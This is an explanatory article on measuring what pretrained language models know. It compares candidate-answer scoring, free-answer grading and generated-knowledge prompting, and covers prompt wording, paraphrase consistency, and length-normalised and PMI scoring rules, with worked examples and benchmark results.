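# Drawing Out What a Pretrained Language Model Knows: Scoring Candidate Answers and Generating Knowledge First

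## How a language model holds facts, and two ways to ask for them

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict text. Its training data is a very large collection of documents, and by learning to predict them it also acquires facts, such as who wrote a book or which city is a country's capital. Researchers test which facts a model holds in two main ways. They can give it candidate answers and compare the probabilities it assigns to them, or they can have it write an answer, either directly or after writing out relevant knowledge or reasoning. The two methods can give different results for the same fact in the same model, so anyone running or judging such a test needs to know what each method measures.

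### Tokens, parameters and training

A language model reads and predicts text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Common English words are mostly single tokens, and rarer ones consist of several. Given a stretch of text, the model returns a probability for every token that could come next. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the example "So long and thanks for", after which a model might give "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33.

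The network computes these probabilities using numbers called parameters. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion of them, and Meta trained it on more than 15 trillion tokens. In this first stage of training, called pretraining, the network predicts each token of the training text from the tokens before it, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the actual next token more likely. The network can better predict the last words of "The author of *A Room of One's Own* is Virginia Woolf" if it holds that fact.

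Two recent experiments link what a model can recall to what was in its training text. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) found that a three-billion-parameter model scored 40.3% on LAMA, a test of factual recall, when trained on ordinary text, but only 3.8% when trained on anonymised text. *NanoKnow* (2026) tested models whose training data is known and found that they were consistently more accurate when that data supported the answer.

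Pretraining yields a base model, which only continues text. Jurafsky and Martin quote an example of this limitation from early work with OpenAI's GPT models. When asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, the model responded with another request, to explain the theory of gravity to a six-year-old. Developers therefore train the base model further on many thousands of requests paired with suitable responses to produce an instruction-tuned model. Chatbots use these models, usually after further training on human preferences and on problems with checkable answers.

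The text a user gives the model is the prompt. The software splits it into tokens, turns each token into a list of numbers, runs these lists through the layers of the network and gets back probabilities for the next token. It picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the computation until the model produces an end marker. In greedy decoding, the software always picks the most probable token, while in sampling it draws one at random according to the probabilities. A setting called the temperature controls how often sampling picks unlikely tokens. With sampling, a model can give different answers to the same prompt even though its parameters haven't changed.

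### The probability of an answer

Most answers are several tokens long, while the model supplies probabilities for one token at a time. Multiplying them gives the probability of the whole answer. With *q* for the question and *a* for an answer made up of the tokens *a*₁ to *a*ₙ:

$$P(a \mid q) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(a_i \mid q, a_1, \dots, a_{i-1})$$

This is the chain rule of probability, which is exact. Suppose a model gives "Charles" a probability of 0.6 after the question "Who wrote *The Origin of Species*?", and gives "Darwin" a probability of 0.9 after the question plus "Charles". The answer "Charles Darwin" then has a probability of 0.54. An evaluator can compute this without having the model generate the answer, by appending the answer to the question, running the combined text through the network and reading off the probability of each answer token.

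In practice evaluators add logarithms where the formula multiplies probabilities:

$$\log P(a \mid q) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P(a_i \mid q, a_1, \dots, a_{i-1})$$

The sum is the answer's log-likelihood, which is zero for an answer the model treats as certain and negative for any other. A larger probability always has a larger logarithm, so taking logarithms doesn't change the ranking of the candidates. Logarithms are useful because a product of many small probabilities soon falls below the smallest number a computer can store, which is around 10⁻³⁰⁸ in the usual format. A text of 400 tokens with a probability of 0.1 each has a probability of 10⁻⁴⁰⁰, which a computer would round to zero, but its log-likelihood is −921. Extra tokens can only lower the total, so long answers tend to score lower than short ones, a bias that normalised scores try to correct.

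### One question asked in three ways

The answer to the question "Which planet has the shortest day?" is Jupiter, which turns once in about 9.9 hours, according to NASA's *Jupiter Facts*.

For candidate scoring the evaluator supplies a list, say Jupiter, Mercury, Earth and Venus, and computes the log-likelihood of each name after the question. The figures here are invented:

| Candidate | Log-likelihood | Probability | Share among the four |
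|---|---|---|---|
| Jupiter | −1.2 | 0.30 | 49% |
| Mercury | −1.6 | 0.20 | 33% |
| Earth | −2.5 | 0.08 | 13% |
| Venus | −3.5 | 0.03 | 5% |

If "Mercury" consists of two tokens with log-probabilities of −1.5 and −0.1, its score is their sum. Jupiter scores highest, so the test records a correct answer. But the four probabilities add up to only 0.61. The other 0.39 is the probability of everything else the model might have written, including "The", "It's" and "Saturn", and candidate scoring ignores it. If "Saturn" alone had 0.35, it would be the model's most likely answer, and the test would still record a correct answer.

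For a free answer, the evaluator sends the question without options and lets the model write. The reply may be "Jupiter", a sentence about Jupiter's ten-hour day, or "Mercury", and a person or program must judge whether it is right. A search for the word "Jupiter" would accept both correct replies, but it would also accept "Saturn, just ahead of Jupiter". The result also depends on chance. If replies are sampled exactly according to the probabilities in the table, only about three in ten would begin with "Jupiter". An evaluator who samples only one reply could easily fail the model on a question that it passes under candidate scoring.

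Knowledge generation adds a step in which the evaluator first prompts the model for relevant facts. A good run would produce rotation times like those in *Why does Jupiter spin so fast?* (O'Callaghan, 2024), which gives about 9 hours 50 minutes for Jupiter, 23 hours 56 minutes for Earth, 1,408 hours for Mercury and 5,832 hours for Venus. The evaluator puts these facts in the prompt before the question, and the model then writes an answer or scores the candidates. The model can now compare four numbers instead of having to recall an odd fact about Jupiter.

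In *Generated Knowledge Prompting for Commonsense Reasoning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2021) tried the version with scoring. They tested the false claim that part of golf is trying to get a higher point total than others. Their scoring model rated the claim true until the prompt also contained a generated statement that the player with the lowest score wins, and then rated it false. A false generated statement can do harm in the same way. If the model writes that Mercury turns once in nine hours, that statement will pull the answer towards Mercury.

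| Method | What the evaluator needs | What comes back |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate scoring | Access to token probabilities; a list of candidates with the right one marked | A score for each listed answer, and so a ranking |
| Free answer | A way to send prompts; a reference answer; a grader | A text, which the grader marks right or wrong |
| Knowledge generation | An additional prompt for the statements; then the requirements of whichever answering method follows | The statements, and an answer that depends on them |

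Access to probabilities often determines the choice. Anyone with suitable hardware can score any text with an open-weight model, because its developer publishes the parameters. The developer of a closed-weight model offers only a website or a programming interface, which may return text without probabilities.

### What "the model knows" can mean

A database stores a fact such as (Dante, born-in, Florence) as a record, which a query either finds or doesn't. A language model's parameters contain no such record. Researchers have linked stored associations to particular layers of the network, but *From Parameters to Answers* (Wei, Fang and colleagues, 2026) points out that this does not explain how an ordinary question retrieves them.

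Wei and colleagues looked at this step in Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct, a small model with 36 layers. They asked which continent Kenya is in, asked the same about China, and recorded the network's internal list of numbers at the end of each question after each layer. They took the difference between the two recordings and removed the part that tracked the continent. What remained mostly reflected the country in the question, and they flipped it to the other country's side. This changed the answer and the information about the continent that later layers formed. The model seems to form the fact during the computation, in response to the question. It is unclear how far this generalises, because in a related test with two countries in one prompt, a Llama model showed no sustained run of layers in which edits to the request had an effect.

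Whether a model counts as knowing a fact therefore always depends on how we ask. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) define knowledge relative to a chosen way of scoring answers. They distrust a single written answer because it can change with the wording of the question or the decoding method. Greedy decoding can even produce a wrong answer when the model assigns a higher probability to a correct one, because it chooses each token without considering the rest of the answer.

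A model may answer correctly by guessing. A random choice among four planets is right a quarter of the time, and a model that only associates Jupiter with superlatives would do better than that without any information about days. *Do correct answers have stable latent knowledge support?* (2026) also notes that a correct output doesn't show whether the knowledge behind it is stable when the question is asked in other ways.

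When a model fails to give a fact, the cause may be how it was asked. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It counted a fact as encoded if the model could reproduce it when prompted with the passage leading up to it, and as recalled if the model answered ordinary questions about it. GPT-5 and Gemini-3 encoded 95–98% of the facts but could not recall 25–33% without first writing out some reasoning. On a plain question-and-answer test, all of those would have looked like facts the models didn't know.

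How much a model appears to know also depends on the rule for counting correct answers. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) treats knowledge as accessible if the model answers correctly on at least one of many variants of a question, including 30 paraphrases. Calderon and colleagues require correct answers to all four of their questions, two of which reverse the fact by asking for its subject given its object. A fact that a model produces under only one wording would pass the first rule but fail the second.

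### Where the two methods came from

Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, proposed treating pretrained models as stores of facts and querying them with fill-in-the-blank sentences. They counted a model as knowing a fact if it could predict the missing word in a sentence such as "Dante was born in ___". Their test, LAMA (for LAnguage Model Analysis), drew on four sources: facts about births and deaths from Wikipedia (Google-RE), 41 relations from the database Wikidata (T-REx), everyday facts from ConceptNet, and 305 questions from the reading test SQuAD, which they rewrote as fill-in-the-blank sentences. For Google-RE and T-REx, they wrote one template per relation, such as "[S] was born in [O]".

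They restricted the missing answers to single tokens because the results for longer answers would also have depended on decoding settings, obscuring the measurement. Every model ranked the same vocabulary of about 21,000 tokens, and a fact counted as a hit only if the right token came first. The best of the six models was BERT-large, which has 340 million parameters. Unlike today's chatbots, it predicts a missing word from the text on both sides of it.

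| Source | Facts | BERT-large | Most frequent answer | Specialised system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google-RE | 5,527 | 10.5% | 4.4% | 7.6% |
| T-REx | 34,039 | 32.3% | 22.0% | 33.8% |
| ConceptNet | 11,458 | 19.2% | 4.8% | – |
| SQuAD | 305 | 17.4% | – | 37.5% |

The specialised system for Google-RE and T-REx extracted facts from sentences known to state them, with generous help in matching names. The one for SQuAD answered questions by searching Wikipedia. In 2019 it was surprising that a model without these aids came close on T-REx. The result is less impressive given that always naming the most common object for a relation already scores 22%, as shown in the column for the most frequent answer. BERT-large did far better on one-to-one relations such as capitals (74.5%) than on many-to-many ones (24.3%), and it got 1.4% of birth dates right.

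Petroni and colleagues regarded such scores as a lower bound on what a model knows, because for some relations a different template worked better. Their sample of individual answers supports this view. For the birthplace of the composer Francesco Bartolomeo Conti, the model ranked Rome first and the correct answer, Florence, second, though both had the same log-probability to one decimal place. The model was also marked wrong for classing the English bulldog under "dogs" because the answer key had "dog". But scores can also overstate what a model knows. Petroni and colleagues cautioned that BERT-large might have learned only which words tend to occur together, and its accuracy on a fact rose with how often the object, but not the subject, appeared in its training text.

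A year later, *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters* (2020) named this kind of test "closed-book question answering". The model has to answer from its parameters, without search or documents. The models in that paper first had extra training in answering questions. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which presented OpenAI's GPT-3, skipped that step. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was pretrained on 300 billion tokens. OpenAI's researchers tested it in both ways.

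On multiple-choice tasks, the GPT-3 researchers compared the likelihood of each completion. Others had scored choices this way before, and *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices* (2023) explains that they did so because a model given only a description or a few examples may write something that is not among the options. On open questions, GPT-3 wrote its answers, and the researchers marked them with measures such as exact match with a reference. GPT-3 got 64.3% on the trivia test TriviaQA with no worked examples in the prompt and 71.2% with several. On another set, WebQuestions, adding examples raised its score from 14.4% to 41.5% without changing its parameters.

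Blank-filling and the GPT-3 tests are now of historical interest. Researchers still score candidate answers on open-weight models, as Gekhman and colleagues do, but evaluators mostly ask current models directly. Calderon and colleagues questioned 13 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Pro, took eight replies to each question, and had another model grade them. They did this without access to the commercial models' weights.

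## Wording the question

Anyone testing a model's knowledge must first decide how to word the prompt. Petroni and colleagues used hand-written templates in LAMA. In the two years after it was published, other researchers looked for better prompts, first among natural sentences and then with algorithms that choose the words. The best reported score for one small model rose from 31.1% to 48.6%, but part of that gain came from prompts that favoured common answers.

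### From hand-written templates to trained vectors

BERT wrongly completed "DirectX is developed by" with Intel, but correctly completed "DirectX is created by" with Microsoft. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019) reported this example in *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?* and collected new templates in two ways. They searched Wikipedia for sentences that mention both the subject and the object of a known fact, and kept the words linking the two. They also paraphrased existing templates by translating them into German and back. They picked the best template for each relation using a separate set of about 950 facts for that relation.

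With one template per relation, accuracy rose from 31.1% to 34.1% for BERT-base (110 million parameters) and from 32.3% to 39.4% for BERT-large. Some very small edits had large effects. For example, changing "plays in" to "plays at" in the template "[S] plays in [O] position" raised accuracy on that relation by 23.2 percentage points.

Jiang and colleagues also combined templates. For a subject *x*, a candidate object *y* and templates *t*₁ to *t*ₖ, the combined score is a weighted average of log-probabilities:

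$$s(y \mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i \log P(y \mid x, t_i)$$

The weights add up to 1 and can be equal or fitted to the training facts. In the DirectX example, Microsoft has log-probabilities of −2.21, −1.77 and −2.23 under three templates, an average of −2.07. Intel has −1.06 and −2.30 under two of them. Under the third, "[O] released the DirectX", Intel falls outside the top five and so below −3.19, so its average is at most −2.18. Microsoft wins because averaging logarithms penalises a candidate that has a very low probability under any one template. With fitted weights, BERT-base reached 39.6% and BERT-large 43.9%.

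*AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) dropped the requirement that templates be readable. Its templates consist of the subject, five or seven "trigger" tokens and the blank. The search starts with placeholders in the trigger positions. At each step it uses the model's gradients to estimate which replacements for one token would most increase the probability of the right answers on a set of training facts. It then tests the most promising candidates and keeps the best. For the position an athlete plays, the search produced "[S] ediatric striker ice baseman defensive [O]". BERT-base scored 43.3% with such prompts.

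OptiPrompt, from Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, does without words altogether. It directly trains a few vectors, the lists of numbers that normally stand for tokens, and leaves the model's parameters unchanged. For each relation it minimises the average negative log-likelihood of the right answers over *N* = 800 training facts:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \log P(y_j \mid x_j, v_1, \dots, v_m)$$

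Here *v*₁ to *v*ₘ are the trained vectors. The method reached 48.6% when training started from the vectors of the hand-written template. But for one-to-one relations such as capitals, the hand-written template was still the best, with 68.0% against the method's 59.6%.

### Right answers without the fact

These methods all use training facts, and for many relations a few answers are much more common than the rest. In the data that Zhong and colleagues examined, French was the answer for 60% of the facts about native languages, and Antarctica for 72% of those about continents. A prompt that makes "Antarctica" likely will score well on continents even if the model has learned no geography. Keeping the training and test facts separate doesn't prevent this, because both sets have the same common answers.

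Shin and colleagues had tried to guard against it by barring proper nouns and the training answers from their trigger tokens, but they still noticed that prompts often just made the most common answer more likely. Zhong and colleagues found that one AutoPrompt template, for the relation "position held", produced "bishop" for every example in LAMA.

To see how many answers could be predicted from the training facts alone, Zhong and colleagues first fitted simple statistical models to them, without a language model. A naive Bayes classifier, which predicts the answer from the words in the subject's name, got 24.6% of LAMA right. It did especially well on manufacturers (62.0%), because a product's name can contain its maker's name, as in "BMW M Coupe". They then ran the prompt searches on a copy of BERT with random parameters. Such a network holds no facts, so any correct answers must come from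 the training data. AutoPrompt got nothing right, but OptiPrompt still got some answers right, mostly by making the network give the most common answer. When only the input vectors were random, both methods had some success.

Zhong and colleagues then divided LAMA in two. They called a fact easy if naive Bayes or a partly or wholly randomised BERT could predict it after training on the other facts. That left 23,493 hard facts out of 34,039. The results are for BERT-base:

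| Facts | Hand-written | Mined or paraphrased, one per relation | AutoPrompt | OptiPrompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 41.5% | 47.0% | 68.2% | 75.6% |
| Hard | 24.3% | 25.6% | 26.7% | 33.0% |
| All | 31.1% | 34.1% | 42.2% | 48.6% |

The AutoPrompt score is slightly lower than the one Shin and colleagues reported, probably because the vocabulary was different. AutoPrompt scored 26.7 points higher than the hand-written templates on the easy facts but only 2.4 points higher on the hard ones. OptiPrompt scored 8.7 points higher than the templates on the hard facts, so it probably draws out some knowledge that they miss. But some hard facts may also be predictable from the training data in ways the controls didn't catch. Both methods also introduced errors, such as placing Snowdon, a mountain in Wales, in Antarctica.

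Hand-written templates can favour particular answers too. Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, hid the subject and gave BERT-large prompts such as "[blank] was born in [blank]". In more than half of the relations, its predictions without a subject correlated at over 0.6 with its predictions with one. They also built a new test set with the same 41 relations, in which every answer to a relation occurs equally often. Precision fell from 30.36% on LAMA to 16.47%. Some of that fall may be because an even distribution includes more rare answers, which a model is less likely to have learned. But the model still favoured a few answers. Its five most frequent predictions per relation covered 52% of the cases, while the five most frequent true answers covered 8%.

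Cao and colleagues found that the higher-scoring templates were those whose predictions, with the subject left out, came closest to the distribution of answers in LAMA. For the place where someone worked, "[S] was born in [O]" scored 40.25% and "[S] used to work in [O]" only 11.01%. The first template is about birthplace, so its higher score can't mean that it retrieves workplaces better.

Petroni and colleagues could treat their scores as a rough lower bound because they had not fitted their templates to any facts. That argument does not hold for a trained prompt. The survey *Give Me the Facts!* (2023) concluded that it remained unclear whether optimised prompts add knowledge of their own. It also suggested that some of the gains may instead come from paraphrases that are closer to the pretraining text.

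### Agreement across paraphrases

Evaluators can also ask for the same fact in several ways and count how often the answers agree. Elazar, Kassner and colleagues built ParaRel, a set of 328 templates for 38 relations, for this purpose in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (2021). They measured consistency on the 31 relations where a subject has only one right object, and let the model choose only among objects that occur with the relation.

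Consistency is the share of answer pairs that match, and a fact with *n* templates yields *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. For the maker of the Nissan Livina Geniss car, BERT-large's answer was Nissan after "is produced by" but Renault after both "is created by" and ", created by". One of the three pairs matches, so consistency across these templates is 33%.

Across all 31 relations, BERT-large had a consistency of 61.1%, the highest of the models tested. Its consistency ranged from 92% for capitals to 44% for owners. With the original LAMA templates, the model got 48.1% of the facts right. It got 29.5% right under every template and 65.7% under at least one, so the estimate of what it knew more than doubled if one correct answer was enough.

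Consistency alone is not evidence of knowledge. A program that always gives the most common answer is perfectly consistent, but in this test it was right 23.1% of the time. Counting every fact that the model gets right at least once can overstate what it knows, because each new wording is another chance to guess. On a question with four options, six independent random guesses include the right answer 82% of the time.

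### What solved examples add

A base model may continue a question with another question, so evaluators often begin the prompt with a few example questions, each followed by its answer, and end it with the new question and an empty answer line. *Psychometric Alignment* (2024) reports that base models needed three examples to give answers in a consistent format, while instruction-tuned models needed none. *Beyond Metrics* (Pimentel, Christophe and colleagues, 2024) explains that examples also make the model less likely to answer with an unrelated word.

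Cao and colleagues tested whether examples also help a model recall facts by putting ten before each LAMA query, none with the same answer as the query. For a query about Steve Jobs's birthplace, an example might be "Obama was born in Hawaii". BERT-large's precision rose from 30.36% to 36.23%, but the examples mostly showed the model what type of answer to give. When the researchers ranked the right answer only against others of the same type, such as one city among other cities, its rank improved in 33% of cases and got worse in 31%.

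GPT-3's large gain from examples on WebQuestions may partly have the same explanation. A base model's low score without examples may therefore be a poor measure of its knowledge. The choice of examples is also part of the wording. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) tested some benchmarks with 50 random sets of 16 examples, and others with 50 different orders of the same six examples.

### Is the model sensitive, or the scoring?

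The LAMA results come from small, early models and a strict marking rule. Developers train current chat models on requests in many forms, so the wording should matter less. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven such models with 12 prompt templates on each of six benchmarks. The templates varied the instructions and the answer format, for example by labelling options with numbers instead of letters, but kept the task content the same.

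They scored the results in two ways. One used fixed rules, comparing log-likelihoods for multiple-choice questions and extracting the answer by pattern for most open ones. The other used a judge model to compare the written reply with the reference answer. On the science questions of ARC-Challenge, the log-likelihood accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. The ranking of the four open-weight models also became much more stable with the judge. The average rank correlation between templates, which is 1 when two templates put the models in the same order, rose from 0.30 to 0.92.

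For multiple-choice questions, this comparison changes both the form of the answer and how it is marked, because the fixed rule scores candidates while the judge marks written answers. The mathematics benchmark MATH separates these changes better, since the models wrote their answers under both methods. Its rules could recognise equivalent expressions, and the rankings were about as stable as with the judge (0.96 for both). Inflexible marking therefore seems to explain many of the large swings.

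It doesn't explain all of the variation. Hua and colleagues had people mark replies to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. The verdict was the same under every template for 73% of the questions and changed with the template for the other 27%.

In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reworded the question itself. They had GPT-4.1-mini write paraphrases, discarded those too similar to the original, and used two automatic checks to make sure the meaning was the same. Human annotators agreed with the checks in 92–98% of cases. Thirteen models then wrote free-form answers, with decoding set so that the same prompt always gave the same reply.

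Rewording the questions usually changed average accuracy by no more than five points. On the short factual questions of SimpleQA, GPT-4.1 scored 38.3% with the original wording and 37.4% on average over all wordings. Verdicts on individual questions were much less stable. For up to 23% of questions, the verdict on the original wording differed from the most common verdict across the wordings. Average accuracy can stay the same even if every verdict changes. For example, a model that answers only the first 50 of 100 questions correctly with one wording, and only the last 50 with another, scores 50% both times.

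The 23% can include switches between a wrong answer and no answer, because on the factual questions the verdict could also be "not attempted". GPT-3.5 had a mismatch of 21.8% on SimpleQA, but it was right on only 9.1% of the original questions and 6.8% by majority verdict. Even if those two groups didn't overlap, they could account for only 15.9 points of the mismatch. The rest must be cases where the model switched between a wrong answer and no answer.

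Other results also suggest that some of the sensitivity lies in the models. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) found that 15–30% of multiple-choice questions received more than one answer across six wordings. In *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, Liu and Chu (2026) found that the template usually had more effect than the question on the raw scores from which a model computes its token probabilities. However, a shift in these scores doesn't necessarily change the top answer, and Calderon and colleagues found that phrasing had no significant effect in their tests of Wikipedia facts.

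For current instruction-tuned models, a large swing in overall accuracy is a reason to check first how the answers were marked. Even with good marking, some smaller instability remains on individual questions. Candidate scoring is also sensitive to how the options are worded. In *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026), a one-billion-parameter model scored 33.3% with the original English options and between 62% and 71% when the researchers paraphrased only the correct one.

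### A procedure for choosing the wording

1. Write five to ten natural paraphrases before looking at any results, and have someone check that they ask for the same thing. A template about birthplaces can't stand in for one about workplaces, however well it scores.

2. Keep everything else the same. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) lists the task, the inserted content, the answer format, the amount of reasoning and the scoring method. If a judge model does the marking, its instructions should stay fixed too, since the wording of a judge's prompt can affect its verdicts, the problem that *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) addresses. For a base model, use the same number of solved examples throughout, and repeat the test with different sets of examples.

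3. Put every question to the model in every wording, and report the mean and the spread. If five wordings score 61%, 62%, 62%, 64% and 66%, the mean is 63% and the standard deviation is 2 points. Reporting only the best wording would give 66%. Add the share of questions that the model gets right under every wording and under at least one, together with the number of wordings.

4. If replies are sampled, run each prompt several times to separate the effect of wording from chance. *Brittlebench* (2026) splits the variance of a right-or-wrong result *Y* into three parts, for the question *D*, the wording *P* and the run *R*:

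$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = \mathrm{Var}_D(E[Y \mid D]) + E_D[\mathrm{Var}_P(E[Y \mid D,P])] + E_{D,P}[\mathrm{Var}_R(Y \mid D,P)]$$

Suppose there are two questions, each asked in two wordings, and repeated runs always give the same answer. The model gets the first question right under both wordings and the second under only one. The total variance is 0.1875, of which 0.0625 comes from the questions and 0.125, or two-thirds, from the wording.

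5. Don't tune a prompt on the test facts. If a search is necessary, run it on separate facts, repeat it on a randomly initialised copy of the model, and test the resulting prompt with the subject removed. Report those results beside the main score, along with the score from always giving the most common answer.

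## Scoring candidate answers by their probability

An evaluator who scores candidate answers needs a rule for turning token probabilities into a choice. The simplest rule is to pick the candidate with the highest log-likelihood, but this favours short answers and common phrases, so researchers have proposed several corrections. On some benchmarks, switching rules changes accuracy by more than 20 percentage points with the same model, questions and prompts.

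### The algorithm

1. Write the prompt so that the answer comes next, for example by ending it with "Answer:". In the basic version, the prompt doesn't list the candidates.

2. Append the first candidate, starting with a space. Most tokenisers, the programs that split text into tokens, join a space to the word after it. A space left at the end of the prompt would therefore give the answer an unusual first token.

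3. Run the combined text through the model once and read off the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens. The value for the first of them appears at the last position of the prompt, because the output at each position is for the next token.

4. Add them up to get the candidate's log-likelihood, and apply a correction if the scoring rule has one.

5. Do the same for the other candidates and choose the one with the highest score. Accuracy is the share of questions on which this choice is the right answer.

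When two candidate answers have very close scores, small differences in the arithmetic can change which one ranks higher. Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) point out in *OLMES*, a standard for testing base models, that the type of processor and the number of texts it handles at once can cause such differences.

### Raw scores and length

The raw score is the log-likelihood itself:

$$s_{\text{raw}}(a) = \log P(a \mid q)$$

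Scoring answers by their probability favours short ones, most clearly when one candidate is the beginning of another. "New York" will always score at least as high as "New York City", whatever the question. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues, 2023) found such pairs in up to 24 of 1,140 questions from MMLU, an exam-style benchmark covering 57 subjects.

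Length normalisation divides the log-likelihood by the number of tokens, characters or bytes in the answer:

$$s_{\text{token}}(a) = \frac{\log P(a \mid q)}{n_{\text{tokens}}(a)} \qquad s_{\text{char}}(a) = \frac{\log P(a \mid q)}{n_{\text{chars}}(a)} \qquad s_{\text{byte}}(a) = \frac{\log P(a \mid q)}{n_{\text{bytes}}(a)}$$

Computers store text in bytes. An unaccented English letter takes one byte, so the last two rules agree on most English answers. In the usual encoding, "é" takes two bytes and most Chinese characters take three.

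Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, discuss a question about what a person should use to submerge himself in water. It comes from CommonsenseQA, a benchmark of everyday questions. The options include a cup, a puddle and a whirlpool bath. The log-likelihoods here are invented, and the last column is for PMI scoring, which subtracts the score without the question from the score with it:

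| Candidate | Tokens | Characters | Raw score | Score without the question | Per token | Per character | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup | 1 | 3 | −3.5 | −4.5 | −3.50 | −1.17 | 1.0 |
| Puddle | 1 | 6 | −3.6 | −5.6 | −3.60 | −0.60 | 2.0 |
| Whirlpool bath | 3 | 14 | −9.0 | −14.0 | −3.00 | −0.64 | 5.0 |

The cup has the highest raw score. Dividing by the number of characters ranks the puddle first, while dividing by the number of tokens ranks the whirlpool bath first, as does PMI scoring. "Puddle" does well per character because it is a single token with six letters, so the rule divides the logarithm of only one probability by six.

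An answer's length in characters depends on whether the space before it is counted. Gu and colleagues count it, which makes the lengths 4, 7 and 15. The puddle still ranks first here, but counting the space could change the ranking when the scores are closer.

Holtzman and colleagues offer two explanations for why dividing by length helps. Models may give slightly too much probability to irrelevant tokens at every step, so a long answer loses more in total. Length may also roughly measure how unlikely the phrase is in general. Common tokenisers build their vocabulary so that most tokens are about equally frequent, so each additional token makes a phrase rarer by a similar factor. In the invented example, the scores without the question are −4.5 to −5.6 per token, which is why dividing by tokens and subtracting the score without the question pick the same answer.

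Normalisation can also make results worse. Pimentel and colleagues scored Llama 2 70B on HellaSwag, where the model chooses the most plausible continuation of a short passage, and on medical exam questions from MedQA. Dividing scores by length in bytes raised accuracy on HellaSwag from 64.8% to 83.8% but lowered it on MedQA from 50.8% to 47.0%. In both benchmarks, right and wrong options have similar lengths. On HellaSwag, the raw score led a smaller model, Mistral 7B, to choose options that were too short. Normalisation reduced this bias but seemed to introduce one on MedQA.

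One possible reason is that the scored answers included the option's letter as well as its text. If the prompt had already listed the options, the model could copy the text after the letter with near certainty. The extra tokens would then barely lower the answer's total log-probability, so dividing by length would favor long options.

### The same probabilities, different tokens

Two models that assign the same probability to every text can still choose different answers when scored per token, because they may split the text into tokens differently. Suppose a second model has the same log-likelihoods as in the example, but its tokeniser splits "whirlpool bath" into two tokens instead of three. That answer's score per token is then −4.5 instead of −3.0, so the cup wins with −3.5, and only one of the two models gets the question right.

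For this reason, EleutherAI's *multiple choice normalization* rejects dividing by the number of tokens. EleutherAI, a research group, maintains the Evaluation Harness, a widely used program for testing language models. The program reports one accuracy from the raw score and another from the score divided by the answer's length in bytes, which doesn't depend on the tokeniser.

Gu and colleagues argue that this objection is irrelevant because the scores only have to rank the answers to one question within one model, where the tokeniser is fixed. That is true of a single ranking, but evaluators usually want to compare accuracy between models, and the example shows that the tokeniser can affect accuracy too. Their stronger argument against dividing by characters is that it favours "yes" in yes-or-no questions simply because "yes" has one more letter than "no".

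The two rules often give similar results. On the nine benchmarks where Gu and colleagues compared them, average accuracy differed by at most 2.3 points. A small difference could still matter when comparing two models with similar scores.

### Surface form competition and PMI scoring

Competition between different wordings of an answer, as well as length, can lead a model to choose badly. For the question about submerging oneself, a model might assign a high probability to "bathtub", which is a good answer but isn't one of the options. The probabilities of all possible texts have to add up to 1, so whatever goes to "bathtub" is unavailable to "whirlpool bath". Holtzman and colleagues call this surface form competition. It penalises correct answers that have more common synonyms. For example, when asked for the most populous nation in North America, GPT-3 ranks "USA" above "Canada", but it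 ranks "Canada" first if the other option is written as "U.S. of A."

PMI scoring compares the answer's probability after the question with its probability after a short, general text *d*:

$$s_{\text{PMI}}(a) = \log P(a \mid q) - \log P(a \mid d)$$

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) measures how much more likely one thing becomes given another. In the example, the question raises the log-likelihood of "whirlpool bath" by 5, which multiplies its probability by about 148. The question multiplies the probability of "cup" by less than 3.

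In the original definition of PMI, the second term is the probability of the answer with nothing before it. Holtzman and colleagues found that these estimates varied wildly, because GPT-2 and GPT-3 weren't trained to estimate the probability of isolated phrases. The researchers instead used the answer's probability after a domain prompt, usually the last words of the real prompt. The domain prompt was "? the answer is:" for CommonsenseQA and "because" for a question about why a bar closed.

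The rule has a second interpretation. By the definition of conditional probability,

$$\log \frac{P(a \mid q)}{P(a)} = \log \frac{P(q \mid a)}{P(q)}$$

The probability of the question, *P*(*q*), is the same for all candidates. PMI therefore ranks them by how likely the question would be given each answer. "Bathtub" and "whirlpool bath" can both make the question likely, so they don't compete for probability. But as Wiegreffe and colleagues note, the questions now compete with each other. If an answer fits many questions, the probability is spread over all of them, so the answer's score is lower for each.

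Holtzman and colleagues compared the rules on eight GPT-2 and GPT-3 models with 125 million to 175 billion parameters, without solved examples in the prompt. PMI scoring gave the best accuracy, or tied for it, on between 62.5% and 87% of the datasets, depending on the model. These are some of the results for the largest GPT-3 model:

| Benchmark | Random choice | Without the question | Raw | Per token | PMI |
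|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 25% | 10.6% | 33.2% | 43.8% | 58.0% |
| CommonsenseQA | 20% | 16.3% | 61.0% | 57.4% | 66.7% |
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | about 25% | 22.6% | 40.2% | 43.2% | 45.5% |
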